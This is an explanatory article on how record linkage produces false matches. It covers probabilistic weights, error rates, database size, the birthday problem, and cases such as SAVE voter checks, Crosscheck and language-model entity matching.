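# False matches when language models link records across databases

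## What does it mean to say that two records are about the same person?

Record linkage means deciding which entries in one or more databases describe the same real thing. Computer scientists usually call it entity resolution or entity matching. A record is a single entry, such as a benefit claim, an arrest or a land title, and an entity is the person, company, parcel or case it describes. Statistical offices link records to count populations, medical researchers to follow patients, and banks to check customers against sanctions lists. For decades, people linked records using fixed rules and statistical scores. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models.

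Pakistan's list of proscribed persons contains two men named Khalid Mehmood. One has an address in Lahore and a father named Muhammad Khan; the other has an address in Attock and a father named Haji Muhammad. Their national ID numbers also differ. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents the two records as an example of a hard case. The pair comes from OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and similar sources into one database. Its matching program, which is not a language model, scored the pair at 0.98, close to the maximum. The program is a logistic regression, not a rule-based system as the paper says. This statistical formula combines 18 measurements, such as how alike the names are and whether the identifiers overlap, into one number.

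Linking two records means claiming that they describe the same person. The claim is false if they describe different people, however alike the records look. For people, the question has a definite answer, even when nobody can find it out. Other kinds of entities need a definition first. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026), which describes a working matching pipeline, gives the example of two restaurant listings with the same phone number, address and city but different names. Whether they count as one restaurant depends on what the database is for.

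### Why a shared number rarely settles the matter

Most of the difficulty would go away if every database stored the same correct number for each person, but few countries have such a system. Germany has no central population register, and under a 2021 law it is adding the tax number to about 50 existing registers as a common identifier. Officials have to find the right number for each old entry using names and birth dates, and *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (Schnell and Weiand, 2026) points out that this is itself a linkage problem. In a pilot with the national weapons register, officials could assign a number to only about 90% of people.

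Even where ID numbers exist, they contain mistakes and gaps. Harron (2022), in *Data linkage in medical research*, notes that this is nearly always true of the NHS number, the British health service's patient identifier. Linkers therefore fall back on names, birth dates, sex and postcodes. But many people share a name, people move and marry, and twins have almost all of these details in common. In the Khalid Mehmood pair, by contrast, both records had ID numbers and the numbers disagreed, yet the pair still scored near the top.

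### From raw entries to a decision

The first step in linking records is cleaning, in which a program puts names, dates and addresses into one format so that "4 March 1981" and "1981-03-04" count as equal. Cleaning cannot supply a birth date that a clerk never entered.

The next step, blocking, is a quick filter that selects which pairs of records to compare in full. A file of only 1,000 records contains 499,500 possible pairs, nearly all of them plainly different people. OpenSanctions keeps an index of name fragments, passport numbers, tax numbers and phone numbers, and passes on only pairs of records that share an entry, called candidate pairs. If two records of the same person share no entry, they are never compared, and no later step can correct the miss. Blocking also makes the remaining task harder, because the pairs of different people that remain have similar records.

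The program then compares the fields in each candidate pair to determine whether to link the records. Simple rules require exact agreement on chosen fields. Harron describes how English hospital records go through three rounds of such rules, using NHS number, birth date, postcode and sex. Statistical linkage gives each pair a score, often by adding up match weights, which measure how strongly each agreement or disagreement counts as evidence. Pairs above a threshold become links. Some systems send doubtful pairs to a person for what statisticians call clerical review. OpenSanctions sets its threshold very low, at 0.15, because it would rather give its analysts too many pairs than miss a sanctioned person. There, an analyst would review a pair that scored 0.98, whereas a system without analysts would merge the two men's records.

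The program then groups linked records into clusters, each holding all the records attributed to one entity. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (Fu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual transitive reasoning: if record A matches B and B matches C, then A and C belong together, and the program need not compare them. One false link can therefore combine all the records of two different people.

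Linking records changes only a database. In the last step, someone acts on the cluster, for instance by stopping a benefit or refusing a tenancy, which lawyers call an adverse action. How much error is tolerable depends on that action. Harron contrasts using linked records to guide who is given drugs, where a false match could send treatment to the wrong patient, with using them to send screening invitations, where a few mistaken letters do little harm.

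### Counting the errors

A false match links records of different entities, while a missed match fails to link records of the same entity. Suppose an agency compares 100,000 candidate pairs, of which 100 describe the same person.

| | Same person | Different people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Not linked | 10 | 99,840 | 99,850 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that the program wrongly linked, which is 60 out of 99,900, or 0.06%. The false discovery rate is the share of links that are wrong, which is 60 out of 150, or 40%. Both rates count the same 60 mistakes, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a false match rate of 0.06% even though a caseworker who opens a linked file has a 40% chance of seeing the wrong person's record in it.

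Precision is the share of links that are right, here 60%, so it is simply one minus the false discovery rate. Recall is the share of true matches found, 90 out of 100. Researchers often fold the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.72

A matcher with 90% precision and 60% recall would also have an F1 of 0.72, while making far fewer false matches. A wrongly linked person can therefore learn very little from F1 alone about how often the matcher makes that mistake.

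The gap between 0.06% and 40% comes from the proportion of matches to non-matches among the pairs. Non-matches usually far outnumber matches, so Harron considers precision and recall more informative than measures that count correctly rejected pairs. Where most pairs are matches, the false match rate can exceed the false discovery rate. About 77% of the pairs in the OpenSanctions collection are true matches, and the regression matcher's results there work out to a false match rate of roughly 62% and a false discovery rate of roughly 16%.

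Real linkages range from very good to nearly useless. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) tests a partly rule-based, partly statistical method for linking the hospital records of English mothers and babies. The test used 72,817 babies whose mothers were known from another source. The method made 72,520 links, of which 636 were wrong, a false discovery rate of 0.9%. (The paper calls this the "false match rate", so the definition behind other published figures with that name needs checking.) Recall was 98.7%, counting as misses both the 297 babies who got no link and the 636 who were linked to the wrong mother.

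*Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, on stillbirths and dengue during pregnancy in Brazil, reported much poorer results from statistical linkage. There were 191 true matches to find. With a strict threshold, the software made 125 links, 23 of them false. With a looser threshold, it made 788 links, 674 of them false. The looser threshold found 12 more true matches but added 651 false ones.

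### Wrong link, wrong record, wrong inference

Linked data can harm a person even when the link is correct. Examples come from Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to check citizenship. The federal government created SAVE about 40 years ago to check immigrants' eligibility for public benefits. In 2025 DHS connected it to Social Security records and invited states to run their entire voter rolls through it. None of the reported errors involves a language model.

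In Boone County, Missouri, SAVE flagged 74 voters as potential noncitizens. More than half turned out to be citizens, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026). One of the flagged men had registered to vote at his own naturalization ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff. The reporters traced such errors largely to old data. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and, according to PolitiFact, the Social Security Administration has historically relied on them to come in and report the change. So a search can find the right person and still return an outdated citizenship status. More careful matching would not fix this error, because the record itself is wrong.

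A missed match made things worse. DHS held more accurate citizenship records of its own, but searching them required the voter's DHS identifier, which officials could not always find. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reported that a state can search SAVE with a name, a birth date and the last four digits of a Social Security number, so false matches are possible too. The number of wrong flags caused by false matches is not publicly known. A federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE in June 2026, but the Supreme Court let it resume, for now, in September. By then, the government's count was more than 65 million voters checked and 28,635 flagged, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). This count does not show how many of the flagged voters are citizens.

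The third kind of fault is drawing a wrong conclusion from the linked records. In July 2026 DHS claimed to have found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reports that most of them had applied to register but were in "pending" status and had never been on the rolls. Even if every link was right and every citizenship entry current, it would still be wrong to infer that an applicant was a voter.

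Public accounts tend not to distinguish these faults. The Center for Election Innovation & Research, whose findings FactCheck.org cites in *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), blames early flags on "outdated, incomplete, or improperly matched data", which covers both wrong records and wrong links. These faults need different repairs. A stricter threshold can keep apart the records of two people named Khalid Mehmood, but it doesn't help a citizen whose Social Security entry is ten years old.

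### Where a language model comes in

A language model is a program that has learned to predict what text comes next from a very large body of text, and can therefore carry out written instructions. It is attractive for linkage because it can work without training on labelled examples from the database being linked. A user gives the model two records as text and asks about them.

The simplest way to use a language model for this is to ask it a yes-or-no question about one candidate pair. *Match, Compare, or Select?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical wording: "Do these two records refer to the same real-world entity?" The instructions around the question matter a good deal. Smith and colleagues told their models to look for contradictions, to treat missing fields as normal, and to answer "same" unless they found an explicit conflict. These instructions work well for the Khalid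 Mehmood pair because the ID numbers conflict. But if one record lacked the ID number and the father's name, the only remaining conflict would be between Lahore and Attock, and a model could reasonably conclude that one man had moved.

A model can also choose among candidate matches. Wang and colleagues had models pick the better of two candidates for a record, or select one from a list. Seeing similar records side by side helps a model distinguish them. But if the right record is not on the list, a model that has to choose will select another person's record, so Wang and colleagues considered a "none of the above" option. They also found that accuracy varied with the right record's position in the list, even though position is not evidence of a match.

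Fu and colleagues have the model sort a small set of records into groups, one per entity, instead of comparing them in pairs. In their worked example, eight records take 13 questions pair by pair but only five when the model sorts up to four at a time. This costs considerably less, but each answer now decides several identities at once. Their method checks for badly formed groups and has the model try again if it finds any.

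In other designs the language model only helps train a second model, which then compares each person's records. *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to label example pairs as "same" or "different" and then trained a conventional matcher on the labels. That matcher reached an average F1 of 0.937, against 0.916 for the same kind of matcher trained on human labels and 0.894 for a pipeline that engineers set up by hand. The test sets were small, from 139 to 1,000 pairs. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey, describes a related method in which a small model learns from the written reasoning of a larger one.

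The model can also write the matching logic, either as program code or as rules for other software. In the pipeline of *Entity Resolution in Practice*, it drafts a document that specifies which fields matter, which variations are acceptable, and what separates a match from a non-match. An expert revises the draft three to five times, a language model labels pairs, and small models trained for the purpose do all the matching and clustering. An agency using such a system could correctly say that no language model decided anyone's case. But if the draft wrongly treated a shared name and province as enough for a match, and the expert didn't correct it, the system could repeat the mistake for every such pair in the database.

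## How does classical record linkage weigh the evidence for a match?

The first computer method for linking records dates from 1959, when Howard Newcombe and colleagues matched 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records (Binette and Steorts, 2020, *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*). No single field was reliable enough to show whether two records belonged to the same couple, so their program calculated how much more probable the whole set of agreements between the records was if they did than if they did not. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong.

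Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *Theory for Record Linkage*, turned this approach into a general model while working at Canada's national statistics office. Two free programs apply it today: Splink, from analysts at Britain's Ministry of Justice, and fastLink, which Enamorado, Fifield and Imai describe in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records* (2019). The model and both programs use statistical linkage, without a language model.

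### What each field contributes

The model uses two probabilities for every field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. It is below 1 because clerks mistype and people move or change their names. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* gives some typical values. If birth dates are well recorded, m might be 0.98. For birth dates, u is about 1 in 10,000 among people born within the same 30-year span, while for sex it is about 1 in 2.

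The match weight compares the two probabilities:

weight if the field agrees = log2(m / u)

weight if the field disagrees = log2((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each positive point of weight doubles the odds of a match, and each negative point halves them. Agreement and disagreement on the same field can change the odds by very different amounts. In *Ignoring Dependency between Linking Variables and Its Impact on the Outcome*, Tromp, Méray and colleagues (2008) linked Dutch midwives' records to obstetricians' records. Agreement on the baby's sex added only 0.99 points, while disagreement subtracted 6.12. Agreement on the mother's birth date added 12.54.

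The third ingredient is the prior, the chance that a randomly chosen pair matches before anyone looks at the fields. The program converts it to the same scale and adds everything up:

total = log2(prior / (1 − prior)) + the sum of the field weights

chance of a match = 2^total / (1 + 2^total)

### Two files of a million people

Suppose two files hold a million records each and have 500,000 people in common. They form a trillion possible pairs, of which 500,000 are matches, so the prior is 5 in 10 million. Let m be 0.95 for every field.

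| Evidence | u | Odds multiplied by | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | −20.93 |
| First name agrees | 0.02 | 47.5 | +5.57 |
| Common surname agrees | 0.01 | 95 | +6.57 |
| Rare surname agrees | 1 in 100,000 | 95,000 | +16.54 |
| Date of birth agrees | 1 in 25,000 | 23,750 | +14.54 |

If the only evidence is that two records share the first name and the common surname, the total is −8.79, or about a 0.2% chance of a match. The shared names make a match 4,500 times more likely, but it was so unlikely to begin with that the records almost certainly belong to two people. If the dates of birth also agree, the chance rises to about 98%. With the rare surname, the two names alone give a chance of about 69%.

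Some software leaves the prior out. Health Samurai, a health software company, documents a matching product that converts the summed weights directly into a score between 0 and 1. That formula would give the pair with the common surname a score of 0.9998, although their real chance of being a match is 0.2%. The documentation warns users to use the score for ranking and not to read it as a measured probability.

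Even a program that includes the prior can give a misleading probability if the prior comes from other files. In the worked example in Splink's guide, two records score 16.14 points from their fields, although two of the five fields count against a match. With the example's prior of about 1%, that score gives a 99.9% chance of a match. With the prior for the two million-record files, it would give about 3.5%.

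### Link, review or leave apart

Fellegi and Sunter's method lets the program link a pair, reject it, or declare it a "possible link" and send it to clerical review. The user first sets limits on the false match rate and on the share of true matches that the program may reject. The program then ranks every possible pattern of agreement by its weight. It links patterns from the highest weight down until one more would exceed the limit on false matches, and rejects patterns from the lowest weight up until one more would exceed the limit on missed matches. The weights at which it stops are the two thresholds, and pairs that fall between them go to review.

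The table gives the expected number of pairs from the two files for each pattern, assuming for simple arithmetic that every surname is as common as the one with u = 0.01.

| Fields that agree | Weight without prior | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 26.7 | 428,688 | 8,000 |
| Surname and birth date | 16.8 | 22,563 | 392,000 |
| First name and birth date | 15.8 | 22,563 | 792,000 |
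| First name and surname | 7.8 | 22,563 | 200 million |
| Birth date only | 5.9 | 1,188 | 39 million |
| Surname only | −2.0 | 1,188 | 9.8 billion |
| First name only | −3.1 | 1,188 | 19.8 billion |
| None | −12.9 | 63 | 970 billion |

Suppose an agency tolerates a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, or about 10,000 false links, and is willing to reject 1% of the true matches. It can link only the pairs that agree on all three fields, because the next pattern would add 392,000 false links. It can reject the bottom four patterns, which leaves about 201 million pairs for clerical review, more than any agency could handle. If it is willing to reject 6% of the true matches, it can also reject the pairs that agree on the names but not the birth date, and the number left to review falls to about 1.2 million. Fellegi and Sunter thought a linkage "of doubtful utility" unless the share of pairs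 needing review was small.

Their rule is optimal in a narrow sense. They proved that no other rule with the same comparisons and the same two error rates sends fewer pairs to review. To hit a rate exactly, the program may have to decide some borderline pairs at random. The proof does not involve the prior, because each error rate concerns only one kind of pair, so it does not guarantee a low false discovery rate. In the table, linking only the pairs with full agreement gives a false match rate of 8 in a billion, and 1.8% of the links are wrong. If the files had only 5,000 people in common, the false match rate would be the same, but about 65% of the links would be wrong.

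An agency can allow for this when it chooses the false match rate and the missed match rate it will tolerate. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* states that the number of links equals the number of true matches when the ratio of the first rate to the second is the same as the ratio of matches to non-matches, here 1 to 2 million. An agency willing to miss 5% of matches would have to hold its false match rate to 1 in 40 million.

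Binette and Steorts describe another approach, which Benjamin Tepping proposed in 1968, of taking whichever action has the least expected harm for each pair. If stopping the wrong person's benefit is 99 times as bad as missing a match, and no one reviews the pairs, a program should link only pairs with more than a 99% chance of matching. The pair with the common surname and the matching birth date has a 98% chance, so it would stay unlinked.

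The rule also treats each pair separately, so it can link one census record to two different people in a survey. When Matthew Jaro matched a 1985 test census of Tampa, Florida, to a follow-up survey, he prevented this by choosing the best set of one-to-one pairs before applying the thresholds.

### Common names, rare names and empty fields

A program that gives every surname agreement the same weight will be wrong about most surnames. With an average u of 0.001, it would overstate the odds of a match tenfold for the common surname in the example and understate them a hundredfold for the rare one. Fellegi and Sunter therefore gave each name its own weight. If recording errors are rare, the weight for agreeing on a name is roughly log2(1/p), where p is the share of people who have that name. The files being linked can provide these shares.

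Separate weights for thousands of names slow the calculation down. Enamorado and colleagues' fastLink first calculates an ordinary match probability, then raises or lowers it according to how common the first name is. This correction comes from Winkler's *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage* (2000). Splink offers a similar adjustment, but if the user leaves it off, every name gets the average weight.

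Fellegi and Sunter gave a missing name a weight of zero, so that it counts neither for nor against a match. Many later researchers instead counted a blank field as a disagreement. If one record in the pair with the rare surname and the same first name has no birth date, the chance of a match stays at 69% with a zero weight but drops to 10% when the blank counts as a disagreement.

Counting blank fields as disagreements protects against false matches but also rejects some true ones. In simulations with California voter records, Enamorado and colleagues found that ignoring the blanks led to fewer false matches and fewer missed matches. Their method assumes that, among matches and among non-matches, whether a field is blank is unrelated to whether it would have agreed. That assumption could fail if, for example, people who move often are more likely to leave the address blank.

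The language models in the OpenSanctions tests were likewise instructed to treat missing fields as neutral, but their default answer was "same", whereas the statistical model starts by presuming that two records don't match. Defaulting to "same" does little harm in a collection of mostly true matches. For random pairs drawn from the two files of a million records each, it would be wrong nearly every time the records contained too little information to conflict.

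### Learning the weights from unlabelled records

An agency seldom has a large set of pairs whose true status it knows, so it has to estimate m and u some other way. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three fields can be enough to do this. Counting how often the fields agree, alone and in combination, gives seven equations in seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u, and the number of matches.

In the late 1980s William Winkler and Jaro independently proposed a more general method, expectation-maximisation (EM), which Splink and fastLink use. The program starts with guesses for the prior and for every m and u, and uses them to calculate the chance of a match for each pattern of agreement. If 1,000 pairs show a pattern with a 70% chance, it counts them as 700 matches and 300 non-matches. It then recalculates the prior and every m and u from these counts. If the birth date agrees in 96% of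 the estimated matches, for instance, 0.96 becomes the new m for birth date. The program repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

EM can work without labels because two records of one person usually agree on nearly every field, while records of two strangers agree on almost none. But EM only finds the two groups of record pairs that best explain the patterns of agreement. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) warns that these groups may not correspond to matches and non-matches, particularly when the files have many errors or few fields in common. In a file with many families, one group could include pairs of relatives.

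Estimation is even harder when matches are very rare. *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) tested EM on simulated registers of 32,000 people, where only one pair in 32,000 was a match. The estimates were good, provided that the program was given the share of matches in advance and the fields were independent. Practitioners used to believe that EM would fail if matches made up less than roughly 5% of the pairs.

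Splink reduces the problem by running EM on pairs that pass a filter. In Splink's *Estimating model parameters*, the program first selects pairs that agree on both first name and surname. It can then estimate m for birth date, city and email, but not for the names, because they agree in every selected pair. Estimating m for the names requires a second run with a different filter.

The fitted model also predicts its own error rate. If a program links 100 pairs that each have a 98% chance of being a true match, two of those links should be false on average. Enamorado and colleagues compared such predictions with the truth in their simulations. The predicted false discovery rate was accurate when half or more of the people in one file also appeared in the other, but significantly too low when only 20% did. Comparing only people born within a year of each other reduced this bias but did not remove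 it. The prediction is therefore least reliable when there are few true matches, which is also when false matches distort the results most.

### Relatives, housemates and evidence counted twice

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are conditionally independent, meaning independent given whether the pair matches. For two different people, sharing a surname must not make sharing an address more likely. For two records of the same person, an error in one field must not make an error in another more likely.

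Both halves of the assumption fail in ordinary life. Someone who marries may change surname and address together, so the program counts one event as two pieces of evidence against a true match. *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010) points out that estimates of m and u lose their meaning when this happens. Families create the opposite problem, because records of different people in the same household agree on several fields.

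Suppose that, in the example of two files of a million records each, every person in one file has two other people at the same address in the other, so u for address is 1 in 500,000. If two records have the same common surname and the same address but different first names, and no birth date, the standard calculation gives a 54% chance that they belong to one person. This calculation assumes that people who live together share a surname only 1% of the time, as strangers do. If half of them share a surname, the true chance is about 2%. For twins, whose birth dates also agree, the standard calculation gives a chance above 99.99% that the two records belong to one person, despite the different first names.

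Agreement on a rare name is also weaker evidence within a family than the name's frequency suggests. Binette and Steorts reprint entries from the voter roll of Durham County, North Carolina, that include two men with the same unusual name and middle initial, a "Jr" aged 26 and a "Sr" aged 55. Frequency weighting would count their shared name as strong evidence that the records match, but the likely explanation is that a father gave his son his name.

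Tromp and colleagues measured this inflation in the Dutch birth records, which contained both the baby's actual birth date and the expected one. The two dates are naturally close, so treating them as independent gave too much weight when both agreed: 16.87 points instead of the correct 13.55. This overstated the evidence about tenfold. Yet with nine fields to compare, correcting the weights removed only 58 of 65,845 links. With five fields, the correction affected substantially more pairs.

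Daggy, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *A practical approach for incorporating dependence among fields in probabilistic record linkage*, looked for duplicates in a county health department's patient registry in Indiana. The standard model produced 1,152 matches. When they accounted for the connection between phone number and zip code, the total fell to 1,082. They suspected that the standard model was merging different patients, but did not check the 70 extra matches.

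Fellegi and Sunter had already conceded that dependence could make the probabilities inaccurate, but they thought the links would be "quite robust" to it if the files contained enough identifying information. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Incorporating Conditional Dependence in Latent Class Models for Probabilistic Record Linkage*, using patient records from two Indiana hospitals and samples of pairs that reviewers had classified by hand. They measured the chance that each model would score a random true match above a random non-match.

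The standard model's performance depended on which fields it could compare. In one set, the pairs all agreed on first name and surname, and the models could compare Social Security number, phone number, zip code and birth date. Every model, including the standard one, ranked true matches above non-matches more than 99% of the time. In another set, the pairs all agreed on Social Security number, which family members sometimes share, and the models could compare only weak fields such as zip code, surname and sex. The standard model estimated that 44% of these pairs were matches, when the true figure was 97%. Its ranking was much less affected than its probabilities, and was right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% for models that allowed for dependence.

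A good ranking helps an analyst who reviews the highest-scoring pairs first. It is less useful to an agency that links every pair above a stated probability of 99%, because that probability may be wrong even if the order is right. A measure of ranking accuracy across all pairs can also hide errors in a small group. Most non-matches pair unrelated people whose records have little in common, so a model can rank nearly all of them correctly while still placing many sibling pairs above true matches. In simulations, Xu and colleagues also found that the standard model's ranking suffered when nearly all pairs were non-matches and the dependence was among them, as in a search through a large population for a few true matches.

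The simplest remedy is to treat connected fields as one. Fellegi recommended this for sex and first name, and Tromp and colleagues did it with the two birth dates. They gave separate weights to agreement on both dates, on either one, and on neither. Other models add terms for the connections between fields, but the user has to choose the right ones. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) caution in *Score test for assessing the conditional dependence in latent class models* that a model with the wrong connections can match records less accurately than one that ignores connections altogether.

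## Why do larger databases produce more false matches, and how is the error measured?

As two databases grow, each person in them has more chances of being mistaken for someone else, but still has at most one true match if neither database contains duplicates. The number of true matches therefore cannot exceed the size of the smaller database, while the number of possible pairs is the product of the two sizes. Doubling both databases doubles the maximum number of true matches but quadruples the number of possible pairs, nearly all of which are records of different people.

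Suppose a program links the two files from the earlier example, which have a million records each and 500,000 people in common. It finds 95% of the true matches and wrongly links 1 in 10 million pairs of records from different people. In the table, both rates stay fixed as the files and the overlap grow.

| Records in each file | People in common | Possible pairs | True links | False links | Share of links that are false |
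|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1 trillion | 475,000 | 100,000 | 17% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 4 trillion | 950,000 | 400,000 | 30% |
| 4 million | 2 million | 16 trillion | 1.9 million | 1.6 million | 46% |
| 10 million | 5 million | 100 trillion | 4.75 million | 10 million | 68% |

If the files double but the overlap stays at 500,000, the false share rises to 46% instead of 30%. This could happen when an agency extends a search to a region where few of its clients have ever lived. To hold the share at 17% while the files and the overlap double, the agency must halve the false match rate by requiring about one more point of match weight, and it loses some true matches as a result. The same arithmetic applies whether a simple rule, a statistical score or a language model links the records.

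Searching for one person also produces more false matches as the database grows. If that person is not in the database, every match is false. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, a search of a million records has about a 10% chance of returning a false match, while a search of 100 million records returns an average of ten.

Blocking avoids comparing many records that belong to different people. *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas, 2014) describes how the U.S. Census Bureau uses blocking in statistical linkage. A file of 300 million records and a reference file of 1.2 billion would form 360 quadrillion pairs, so the program first compares only records from the same small area. It then searches for records still unmatched over wider areas, and eventually by name, sex and birth date alone, so it ends up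 comparing records of different people who live far apart.

Robach, van de Wiel and Hof measured the effect of size in *FlexRL* (2026), using their own statistical program of the same name. They linked two rounds of an Italian household survey using birth year, sex, marital status, birth region and occupation, but no names. In the region of Emilia-Romagna, with about 1,500 people in each file, 26% of the links were false. For the whole of Italy, with about 20,000 in each file, 57% were false. Comparing only people from the same region cut the national figure to 31%, but it also cut the share of true matches found from 39% to 28%. Two other programs made about as many errors with the regional limit as without it.

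### Shared names and shared birthdays

In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is slightly over one half, because 23 people form 253 pairs and any of them could match. Most people expect a lower chance in this "birthday problem" because they think of someone sharing their own birthday. The average number of matching pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A group of 28 people has about one matching pair on average, and a group of 280 has about 107.

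People with the same name can also share a date of birth by chance. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020), in *One Person, One Vote*, counted 39,583 American voters named Michael who were born in 1970. If 400 of them had the same surname, they would form 79,800 pairs, and about 219 of those pairs would share a full date of birth by chance.

The real number would be somewhat higher, because birthdays are unevenly spread. Among voters born in 1970, more had birthdays on weekdays and in the autumn. First names also cluster by date of birth, because women named June were often born in June and many names were popular for only a few years.

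Goel and colleagues used the birthday problem to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. The only details that public voter files consistently give are names and birth dates, and about 3 million pairs of vote records agreed on first name, last name and date of birth. For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, the researchers subtracted the expected coincidences from the observed pairs:

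double votes = (m − s × n(n − 1) / 2) / (1 − s)

Here n is the number of vote records with that name and birth year, and m is the number of pairs among them with the same birthday. The chance s that two people with that name and birth year share a birthday is close to 1/365 but varies with the first name and the year. If 400 records form 225 pairs with the same birthday and chance predicts 219, the estimate is about six double votes, though the method cannot identify which pairs they are.

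The researchers removed records that were likely to have wrong birth dates, such as those listing the first of the month, which officials sometimes enter when the real date is missing. That left 104 million vote records, with 763,133 matching pairs and an estimated 21,724 double votes, which implies that about 97% of the pairs were records of two different people. Scaled up to the whole electorate, the estimate was about one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

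Even that estimate is probably too high, because officials sometimes record a vote against the wrong name. In an audit in Philadelphia, 1% of the people with no vote in the paper poll book had one in the electronic file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall from about 33,000 double votes to about 10,000, and an error rate of 1.3% would explain nearly all of the 33,000. The result also depends heavily on how well the model predicts coincidences. An older method, which ignored changing fashions in names and assumed that birthdays were evenly spread, would have found about 200,000 double votes in the same records that yielded 21,724.

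### The Crosscheck lists

The Interstate Crosscheck Program pooled voter rolls from participating states to find people registered in more than one. It flagged two registrations in different states if the first name, last name and date of birth matched. In 2012 it processed more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck sent to Iowa before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of them, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. Two different people have the same four digits only 1 time in 10,000, so comparing the digits shows fairly reliably which matches were false.

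| | Same digits | Different digits | Share with different digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with both numbers known | 25,987 | 8,913 | 26% |
| Pairs in which both registrations had a vote | 7 | 1,476 | 99.5% |

Crosscheck's rule was therefore wrong about a quarter of the time as a test for double registration, and nearly always wrong as a test for double voting. Many of the registration matches were true because people often move and leave an old registration behind, while almost all of the voting matches were coincidences because hardly anyone votes twice. The birthday model, which did not use the digits, had predicted 99.4%.

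Crosscheck blurred this difference in its 2013 publicity by describing 1,395,074 registrations that shared a name and birth date as "potential duplicate voters".

Indiana acted on such matches by telling its local registrars to cancel a registration if another state had a newer one with the same name and birth date. Among the Iowa pairs with the same digits, 2,542 people had voted using only the older registration, and seven had apparently voted twice. Cancelling the older registrations would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented. These links were correct, but it was wrong to infer that the older registration was out of date, because someone who moves away and later returns may be using it.

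Among the false matches, where the digits differed, the same policy could have cancelled up to another 3,154 registrations that people had used to vote. Officials often could not have caught these mistakes, because at least one state lacked the digits in 65% of all the Iowa pairs.

### Estimating error without knowing the true matches

Most agencies have nothing like those digits to check their links against. The easiest alternative is to add up the chances of error that the linkage program assigns to its links, as fastLink does. *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* (Block, 2018) proposed a version for Canada's register of voters that relies on birth dates. Two different people have about a 0.01% chance of sharing a typical date of birth. If 100,000 pairs of records agree on name and 1,000 of those also agree on birth date, about 10 of the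 1,000 are coincidences, so each has a 99% chance of being a true match. If a million pairs agree on name and 1,000 of those also agree on birth date, about 100 are coincidences and the chance is 90%.

Block's method assumes that two different people share a birth date only by chance, independently of anything else in their records. Twins violate this assumption, and so do people whose names were popular for only a few years. Programs that combine several fields face a similar problem with names. Resnick (2017) points out that two strangers with the same first name are more likely to share a surname, because first names and surnames both vary with ethnicity. Goel and colleagues decided against adding up probabilities for double voting because less than 1% of the records overlapped, and small errors in each probability would have accumulated across a huge number of pairs.

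An agency can instead have people review a random sample of its links. If reviewers find 20 errors in 400 links, the best estimate of the false discovery rate is 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 8%. If they find no errors in 300 links, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. The sample has to come from the links because, at a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, reviewers would probably find no false matches in a million randomly chosen pairs of records.

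Review also works only if reviewers can recognise an error. Block gives the example of a Robert J Smith and a Bob Smith, both born on July 9, 1963, with different addresses. They could be one man who has moved or two different men, and a reviewer who sees only these fields can't tell which.

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, estimated error from the spread of match weights. True matches mostly have high weights and false ones lower weights, so the weights form two overlapping groups. The method fits a curve to each group and calculates how much of the false group lies above any given threshold. (Their "false-match rate" is a share of the links, so it is a false discovery rate.)

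Estimating the shape of the curves requires some pairs already known to be true or false matches. Layne and colleagues produced these without human reviewers by taking records with confirmed Social Security numbers, removing the numbers, and linking the records again by name, birth date and address. If the new link led to a different person, they counted it as a false match. The estimates are reliable for other records only if those records contain similar errors. Records with no confirmed number may well contain more errors, and the method would then understate their rate of false matches.

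*Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), published by the Census Bureau, offers a method that doesn't need record pairs whose true match status is known. The method works only for files where true matches are clearly separated from other pairs. The paper concludes that estimating both false matches and missed matches without pairs of known status is "likely impossible" in general.

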